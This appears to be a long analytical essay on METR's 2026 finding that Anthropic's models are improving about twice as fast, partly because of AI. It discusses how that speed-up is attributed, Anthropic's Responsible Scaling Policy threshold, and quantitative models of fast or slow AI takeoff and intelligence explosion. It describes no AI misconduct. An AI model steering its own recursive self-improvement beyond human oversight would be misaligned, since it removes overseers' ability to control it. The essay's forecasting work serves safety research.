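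Progress on benchmarks might spread to messier fields, where data is scarce. A system built to do well on benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would make the shortage of data in those fields much less important.

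## Whether AI is already making models improve faster

On November 5, 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, mostly on tasks with clear answers. METR used Anthropic's internal records to look for this acceleration and to work out how much AI had contributed to it.

### What METR could see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes measurements of the main training run and of reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for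 a future model. METR also looked at headcount and how much the staff use AI.

Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the scores in Anthropic's records. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the review. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

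METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's main result, that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic's models made as much progress in 12 months as they would have made in about 23 months at the old pace. Overall, METR thinks the company is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

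The ratio of 1.9 doesn't depend on the size of an AECI point, because if Anthropic doubled the size of every point, both growth rates would halve. But comparing the rates is valid only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. If points have become easier to gain, steady progress would look like an acceleration.

The result depends a lot on unreleased models. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards. The unreleased models also rule out the possibility that progress jumped only once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue for that pattern from the released models alone. Brinsa explains that METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

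In the spring there were good reasons to doubt that AI was already making models improve faster. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, on Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in roughly two months. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, however, the model was roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and was therefore perhaps five times as large. A company can't keep making its models five times larger every few months.

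Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. METR's data extend about half a year further and show the faster pace continuing, which makes chance a much weaker explanation than it was in April.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. An estimate of 1.1 would mean about 13 months of progress in 12 months, which is barely an acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

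METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is only a correction and 1.4 is the better estimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort a comparison that includes them and make 1.9 the better estimate. Progress would have accelerated under either explanation, but the acceleration would be less than half as large at 1.4 as at 1.9.

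### Crediting AI with the speed-up

METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. To make this estimate, it first had to account for other possible causes.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves algorithmic efficiency, including improvements in data and post-training. Efficiency growth must then have increased a lot. Suppose training compute used to grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 13.5-fold. Doubling that pace means growth of 13.5 × 13.5, or about 182-fold a year. If compute still grows only 4.5-fold a year, efficiency must be growing about 40-fold.

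On a log scale, efficiency would be improving more than three times as fast as before. Cotra (2026) gets 2.5 to 3 times from a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A 40-fold gain every year is hard to picture. Anthropic may have found that much, but it may also be that an AECI point now takes less compute to gain than it did in 2024.

The next step is to explain why efficiency improved faster. The company could have hired more researchers, run more experiments, picked up a few unusually good ideas, or got more help from AI. METR had data on headcount and AI use, and its interviews could fill in some of the rest. It concluded that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 and that AI explains most of why the pace is still high. Outsiders can't follow the argument any further, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it,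 according to Cotra. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.)

The 80 percent is a share of the speed-up. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2, so progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates and for a lower share. The calculation assumes AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, which is nearly true.

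| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the speed-up | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Most of AI's effect must come through the people it helps. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Cotra estimates that to double the pace of model improvement by helping Anthropic's researchers, AI would have to give them an uplift of perhaps 10. That is far more than the 2.5 that Kwa found reasonable in July, although staff informally report about 12.

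### Chips for experiments

METR's confidence about compute applies to training runs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that the chips used for research also matter. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration drops below half when we count this expansion separately.

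Suppose AI doubles what researchers get done, and Anthropic also doubles its research compute relative to the old trend. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress then goes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. Without the extra compute, it would go 1.46 times as fast, so AI alone accounts for 46 percent of the speed-up.

The split depends on which input we remove, though. With the extra chips but without the AI, progress would be 1.37 times as fast, so removing the AI would eliminate 63 percent of Anthropic's speed-up. Each input makes the other more useful, and giving a single percentage means crediting that joint effect to one of them.

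If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI in a sense caused both parts of the speed-up, and METR's 80 percent could be right. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging the speed of takeoff, because acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues after compute stops growing. In this example, more than half of the speed-up would disappear without the extra chips.

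### What Anthropic redacted

METR published a table of the evidence it saw but could not describe. Bot Mutiny lists the table's contents as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would want this evidence to check METR's guess about AI's share. For example, a direct estimate of algorithmic progress would show whether efficiency is growing at anything like 40-fold a year.

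METR's conclusions depend on the redacted evidence to different degrees. Its finding of a faster pace rests partly on AECI scores, which METR could discuss publicly, and other researchers can dispute how to fit a line through them. Almost no public evidence supports the 80 percent figure. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

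There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR has an incentive to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and says that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. But it isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

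### An earlier acceleration without AI's help

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already sped up once, in 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, using data from 2023 onward. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

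AI is very unlikely to have caused that acceleration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum written before METR's assessment, Matheus Popst argues that the index began rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers any real help, which Popst dates to models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Popst attributes the acceleration to companies expanding new training methods from a very low starting point, and expects it to end when those methods become expensive.

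METR's comparison partly addresses this because its baseline begins in March 2024. The baseline therefore already includes most of the earlier acceleration, and the factor of 1.9 comes on top of it. The timing of the new acceleration also fits an effect of AI better, since it started around when coding agents became useful. But the 2024 acceleration shows that the pace of progress can roughly double for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, so a second doubling is weaker evidence of AI's influence than it would be if the pace had always been steady.

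Popst's other point is that early growth in reinforcement learning takes little extra compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute on reinforcement learning and 99 on the rest of training. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9 percent. The next tenfold increase raises it by 83 percent, and the one after that makes the total more than five times as large. The first increases could bring a lot of progress while barely raising total compute, so slow growth in the total doesn't rule out this explanation.

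METR had figures for training compute in each area, so it should have noticed if Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning had grown unusually fast after October 2025. Nobody else can check this from the published figures.

*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that credited reinforcement learning with much of the faster progress in 2024 and 2025, expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. Progress at Anthropic sped up in 2026 instead, but the forecast also covers 2027, and Anthropic may have had more room than its rivals to scale up reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's progress slows back down in 2027 while its researchers have even better AI tools, the case that the speedup came from scaling up reinforcement learning while it was still cheap will look much stronger. If the pace holds or rises, that explanation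 will be hard to defend.

### Tasks with clear answers

A company's models can also improve faster on benchmarks than on other tasks. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to wider abilities is uncertain.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference between indexes. Todd reports a best guess that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while the upper end of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Developers can train directly on coding tasks with automatic tests, so scores there might rise quickly without much change in a model's ability to run a messy project. (A commenter pointed out that the two charts of Mythos Preview that Todd compared both used Anthropic's scores, and that one simply converted them to Epoch AI's scale. If so, part of the disagreement came from the conversion.)

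This objection limits the finding, but the finding is still relevant because models improve their successors mostly through coding and experiments. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely for the same reason.

Saturation is harder to allow for. METR notes that models score near the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. Once a model scores 98 percent, even a large improvement can add at most two points, so the index relies on a few hard benchmarks to separate the newest models. That could just as easily hide an acceleration as exaggerate one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

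Todd also looked for signs outside benchmarks. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding the companies together. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate would have risen even if neither company grew faster.

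The price of computing was slightly better evidence. It usually falls by about 30 percent a year, but had just risen by 30 percent in four months. Better algorithms would raise the price by making each chip more valuable, but so would popular new coding tools.

### Public records of optimisation

By August 2026, few of the long-running contests and projects that measure progress in algorithms showed a speedup from AI, as they should if AI were speeding up the discovery of better algorithms everywhere.

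Stockfish, the chess program, has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on Elo, the chess rating system. The rate shows no sign of rising, and developers have credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. The best known bound on how quickly computers can multiply very large matrices has improved only slightly since 2010, and people found every improvement. Since October 2023, nobody has broken the record in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed piece of Wikipedia.

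AI has set records in two contests to train models quickly. In one, competitors train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on a single chip, and an AI system cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent. That was a good improvement for the contest but not an exceptional one. In the other, the NanoGPT speedrun, five contributions credited to AI account for a small share of the total speedup.

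In computer security, by contrast, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities has risen sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics lies in between. Mathematicians posted 743 new papers in combinatorics in July, about twice as many as in January, though the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries.

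Money may explain part of the contrast. Companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security holes, and Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in free model use for finding and fixing them. Hardly anyone spends that much on making a chess program faster. Models may also be worse at optimisation, relative to people, than at finding bugs. That would fit the apple-picking model, in which agents quickly run out of improvements they can reach. Some series also have so few records that a recent change of pace wouldn't be visible yet.

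Secrecy would most directly explain why these records differ from METR's findings. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models, so outsiders may have weaker tools than the company's own staff. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic would help test this explanation, but they are among the redacted evidence.

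A simpler possibility is that AI is helping Anthropic a great deal with data and reinforcement learning but adding little to the search for faster algorithms. These contests wouldn't show that help, because none of them rewards a better collection of practice tasks and most have nothing to do with language models. Yet much of the recent improvement in models seems to come from better data and more reinforcement learning.

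### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold only if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

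Over the year, the company described AI's effect as increasingly close to this threshold. In April it said the effect was well short of a doubling. In August it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

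The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. When METR did its own calculations with the private figures, one leading indicator gave a factor of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as about two than as below two.

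METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had earlier objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The case for the first condition is strong if we accept METR's overall judgement that progress is about twice as fast as before, especially since the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet made. But an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate falls slightly short of the condition, and 1.4 times falls far short, so whether Anthropic meets it depends on which models and benchmarks are included.

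The second condition requires only a plausible link to AI, a much weaker requirement than proof that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up. Tadepalli's argument could still matter, because extra research computing is one of the other inputs that the policy sets aside.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using two different comparisons. Anthropic's public statement in August compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, while the threshold compares overall progress now with overall progress in the past. If the pace has risen 1.9-fold and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could then truthfully deny that AI had doubled its pace, even though it was almost exactly at its own threshold.

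## What the figures imply for a fast or slow takeoff

Anthropic's threshold describes the current pace of progress, but the length of a takeoff depends on whether that pace keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether it will by putting numbers into the formula for feedback strength. They get a result below 1, but changing a single input can push it above 1.

### Fifteen percent per ECI point

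The formula multiplies the return to research by ρ (how strongly research effort responds to capability) and by κ (how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency).

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. They use the threefold annual gain in efficiency from Ho's 2024 study. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold. The two growth rates are equal, so the return is 1.

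The calculation uses 6.5 for κ, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the logarithm of training compute. Using this slope assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, which is doubtful if many algorithms help only in large training runs.

The strength then exceeds 1 if ρ is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI, so to meet this condition, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

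Nobody has measured ρ. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI helped engineers at all. They therefore attribute to the 16-point gap the entire fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, a figure they consider very likely too high. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised the uplift by about 9 percent, which gives a feedback strength of 0.56.

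### How easily the verdict flips

The table is a sensitivity check that holds κ at 6.5 and the growth of research effort at threefold a year, and varies the other two inputs.

| Efficiency gain per year | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Strength if uplift rose fourfold (9% per point) | Strength if uplift rose twofold (4% per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
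| 10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho more recently guessed, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and acceleration sustains itself. But with the twofold uplift that technical workers reported to METR, instead of Anthropic's fourfold figure, acceleration no longer sustains itself.

The one entry above 1 also has a consistency problem. If uplift quadrupled between February 2025 and April 2026, AI alone was making research effort grow more than threefold a year. Combined with the threefold growth from staff and chips, research effort was growing about tenfold a year. Tenfold growth in efficiency would then imply a return of 1, and the threshold would go back to 15 percent. The entry holds only if efficiency was already growing tenfold a year before AI gave researchers much help. That is possible, because much of the evidence behind Ho's guess comes from before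 coding agents were useful.

Another reason all the entries are probably too high is that research effort includes the chips used for experiments, which uplift does not measure. If researchers account for a third of research costs, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. The strength is then 0.19 with a threefold efficiency gain and 0.39 with a tenfold one.

The 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which most of the gain came late, but the surveys don't clearly show that each ECI point has become more valuable. Anthropic's survey figure rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. If its models gained the usual 14 ECI points a year, they gained about 8 in that time, each worth 15 percent. However, the April figure is for Mythos Preview, which scored well above Anthropic's trend. The AI Futures Project corrects for this by, in effect,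 spreading the gain over about a year of normal progress, which lowers the value of each point to between 8 and 9 percent.

We can also estimate ρ from spending. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that one more ECI point improves AI researchers about as much as having 15 to 30 percent more of them. If a developer spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI researchers, a point raises total effort by 3 to 6 percent. Even with the 30 percent estimate, the developer would have to spend at least half its budget on them for a point to raise total effort by 15 percent. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computation for coding agents suggests that the share is rising fast. Feedback could therefore get stronger simply because companies move money from people to agents.

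### Returns to research on software

Most takeoff models begin later, when AI can already do all AI research. The return to research then determines how strong the feedback is, so the models need an estimate of that return.

In their Forethought report on software-driven takeoff, Eth and Davidson collected evidence on how fast software improves. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Across algorithms more broadly, close to half of the types studied had hardly improved in decades. For language models, Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, in both training and running them.

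According to one comparison of software progress with growth in the number of researchers, software probably improves faster than research effort grows. That puts the return above 1, which is enough for acceleration to sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

Whether the figures imply a fast or slow takeoff depends on how much of the growth in efficiency came from researchers' work. Suppose staff grow two- to threefold a year while efficiency grows fourfold. If labour accounts for all of that growth, the return to labour is between 1.3 and 2. But companies were also buying more chips for experiments. If labour accounts for only half of the growth, the return falls to between 0.6 and 1, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down or at best keep its pace.

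In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjust the return downwards for limited compute, and upwards because AI researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous. Their estimates of the return range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think it about 60 percent likely that progress would speed up further after AI takes over the research.

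### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden's simulations start with the 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought's interviewees imagined, on a fixed stock of chips. The return to research is one of three quantities that drive the results, along with:

- The initial speed-up. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
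- The distance to the limits of software. Efficiency can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. About four of these would bring training to the efficiency of human learning, and the rest is mostly guesswork.

Assuming that software supplied half of recent progress, an eightfold speed-up in software on fixed chips would make AI progress as a whole four times as fast as before.

The table shows their results beside a simpler calculation that uses the same assumptions about the initial speed-up but then holds the pace constant.

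| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 10% | 0% |

Feedback barely changes the probabilities over a full year, because the runs that accelerate and those that slow down roughly cancel out, but it matters much more for short bursts. The 60 percent that people quote from this work is therefore mainly a guess about the first jump.

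Evidence for that jump comes from researchers' estimates. Forethought's five interviewees gave an average speed-up of 5 times for overall progress, and 14 times when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden convert these to 10 and 28 times for software alone. *AI 2027* derives a software speed-up of 21 times from researchers' estimate that they would be 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute.

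Feedback also weakens early in a typical run. The return falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limits of software. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, measured in doublings. If the limits are ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends once software has improved about 46-fold, though progress stays fast for a long time afterwards.

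How long a takeoff lasts depends on how far AI has to improve as well as how fast it improves. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold rise in effective compute might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so a millionfold rise would take six years at the recent pace, three years at twice that pace, and about seven months at ten times that pace.

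### From automated coding to AI that surpasses experts

Davidson's 2023 forecast included growing spending and better chips as well as software. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the forecast put about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow less than a year later. The review describes this takeoff as continuous but still dangerously fast.

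The AI Futures Project also simulates the period before AI does all the research. In its model, takeoff starts with an *automated coder*, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for code. It ends about a year and a half later, with AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

In August 2026 the project began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, instead of assuming that better software takes effect immediately. This made takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. Eli Lifland shortens the takeoff because AI could also speed up chip design and production. Brendan Halstead does something similar for the slowest runs, but in a quarter of cases he sets a minimum takeoff length of six months, to allow for delays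 that a simplified model might leave out.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read it as showing that AI progress has been 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

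To update the model, they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimates. When the simulations had to match only the 1.7 estimate, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. A straight line through recent gains in research taste reached the milestone in July or September 2027, and an exponential curve through self-reported uplift reached it in mid-2028.

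Keeping only the runs that match a surprising observation is reasonable if the observation is right, but it selects the wrong runs if the observation is wrong. Here the observation depends on METR's guess about AI's share, which outsiders can't check.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. People who expect a long takeoff often accept that this will happen soon. They doubt that progress in other fields will soon follow, because an AI researcher may still need data from fields where nobody can collect it quickly. METR's report has no evidence on whether this need for data would slow progress.

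*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures model that splits research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, which an AI can practise because the larger run shows whether it was right. The second is judging whether a better score means anything outside the test. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model projects that it will reach top-expert level in June 2027. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029. The one-sixth figure is an assumption.

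### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reaches a similar conclusion with a much shorter argument:

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is the main reason that the pace is still high.
2. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithmic efficiency must be growing perhaps two to three times as fast.
3. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experimental compute in roughly equal measure. If AI adds only labour, the labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so four- to ninefold.
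4. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the new pace, the uplift needed to hold it has risen further, to perhaps 10.
5. Better models will make researchers faster still, and each gain will help to produce the next.
6. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The first two steps are open to the main doubts already discussed. The third step assumes that developers can always make up for scarce chips with more labour. It also leaves out Tadepalli's suggestion that Anthropic expanded its research computing faster than before, in which case researchers would not have needed to speed up as much.

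The fourth step supports the sceptics as much as it supports Cotra. Suppose efficiency is to keep growing 2.5 times as fast as before on a log scale. With a constant return to research, effort must also grow 2.5 times as fast, which means increasing almost 16-fold every year instead of tripling. Staff and chips still supply a factor of 3, so AI must supply the remaining factor of about 5. Because labour has only half the weight, uplift must rise about 27-fold every year, or nearly sevenfold in seven months, just to maintain that pace. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose about threefold between April and November, from 4 to 12.

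The pace wouldn't drop back at once if uplift fell short, because ideas take time to get harder to find. But a doubled pace doesn't imply that acceleration sustains itself. While staff, chips and training runs keep growing at their old rates, a constant feedback strength below 1 raises the pace of progress to a new level and holds it there:

new pace ÷ old pace = 1 ÷ (1 − feedback strength)

A strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace of progress permanently. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast, as METR's central figures imply, the strength could be as low as 0.38.

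The formula assumes that the pace of progress has settled, which is far from certain after one year. The pace may still be climbing, or each new model may add more than the last. Cotra's final step requires one of these to hold now and for another year. Lifland and colleagues think uplift has recently been rising by a larger factor with each ECI point. If they are right, the pace should reach three or four times the old pace during 2027. At a constant strength of 0.5, it would stay at about twice the old pace.

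### The sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he does not expect an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The earlier calibration also gives a value in this range if uplift rose fourfold and researchers account for a third of research costs.

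Naam argues more broadly that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and gains that look large on paper shrink in practice. Developers have also needed exponentially more resources to sustain the pace of progress, and may soon need better AI just to maintain it. Cotra makes nearly the same point in her fourth step.

The weakest part of Naam's essay is the claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration. Naam published it in September 2026, about six weeks before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If AI made that progress 1.6 times as fast and the loop's strength is about 0.38, the loop needs to become two to three times stronger, not 5 to 10 times. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and could be doing so again.

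Part of the disagreement about takeoff is over probabilities that aren't very far apart. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports on a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a sceptic whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20 percent. They agree that either number would justify serious preparation.

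Forecasters who considered a milder acceleration in August 2025 were more doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction.)

### The slower loop through revenue

Everything so far concerns better software. Better models also earn more money, which buys more chips, and more chips make better models. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the incentive with a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office employee. It could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, so companies would buy as many as they could get.

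Cunningham and colleagues take their treatment of this loop from a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes a sum:

feedback through algorithms + feedback through training compute and data + feedback through research compute > 1

The first term is the feedback strength used until now. The other two depend on how much a company's budget grows when its models improve.

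The AI Futures Project finds that leading companies' revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Ten times the training compute also adds about 15 points. So if a company buys ten times the compute, its models gain 15 points, its revenue grows tenfold, and it can buy ten times the compute again. The second term would be almost exactly 1 on its own, and any feedback through algorithms would take the sum above 1.

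That is too generous, because revenue also grew as more people learned to use AI and companies devoted more of their chips to customers. If better models caused half of the logarithmic growth in revenue, the term is 0.5. Adding a feedback strength of 0.4 through algorithms would bring the total to 0.9, before counting the extra research compute. The larger economic loop looks weaker for now. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

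This loop is also slow, because a company that earns more money still has to order chips, find electricity and build a data centre. Investors can shorten the wait by providing money before the company earns it, and outside investment has covered most of the leading developers' spending. That funding can stop if investors lose confidence.

Budgets can't grow tenfold many times, either. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would need $50 trillion after three tenfold increases, a large share of the world's annual output. Local opposition to data centres may limit growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that it ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

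The revenue loop is therefore more likely to sustain a takeoff over several years than to produce one in months. It could also restart a stalled takeoff, since larger training runs may make new algorithms possible.

### Which inputs lead to which takeoff

The table uses Greenblatt's estimate that takeoff requires a millionfold rise in effective compute, and its boundaries are rough. One slow input can outweigh several fast ones. For example, even with a feedback strength of 1.5, takeoff cannot happen in a few months if each generation takes a year.

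| Input | Fast takeoff (months) | Moderate takeoff (one to three years) | Slow takeoff (many years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pace compared with recent years | 10 times or more | 2 to 6 times | Close to the recent pace |
| Feedback strength through algorithms | Above 1 for most of the takeoff | 0.5 to 1, or above 1 for a short time | Below 0.5 |
| Extra research effort per ECI point, at a return to research of 1 | Over 15% | 8 to 15% | Under 8% |
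| First jump in software progress when AI takes over research | 20 times or more | 4 to 12 times | About 2 times |
| Time per generation | Weeks | A few months | A year or more |
| Substitution between labour and compute (σ) | 1 or higher | Slightly below 1 | Well below 1 |
| Room left to improve software | Over 10 orders of magnitude | About 6 orders of magnitude | Too little without many more chips |
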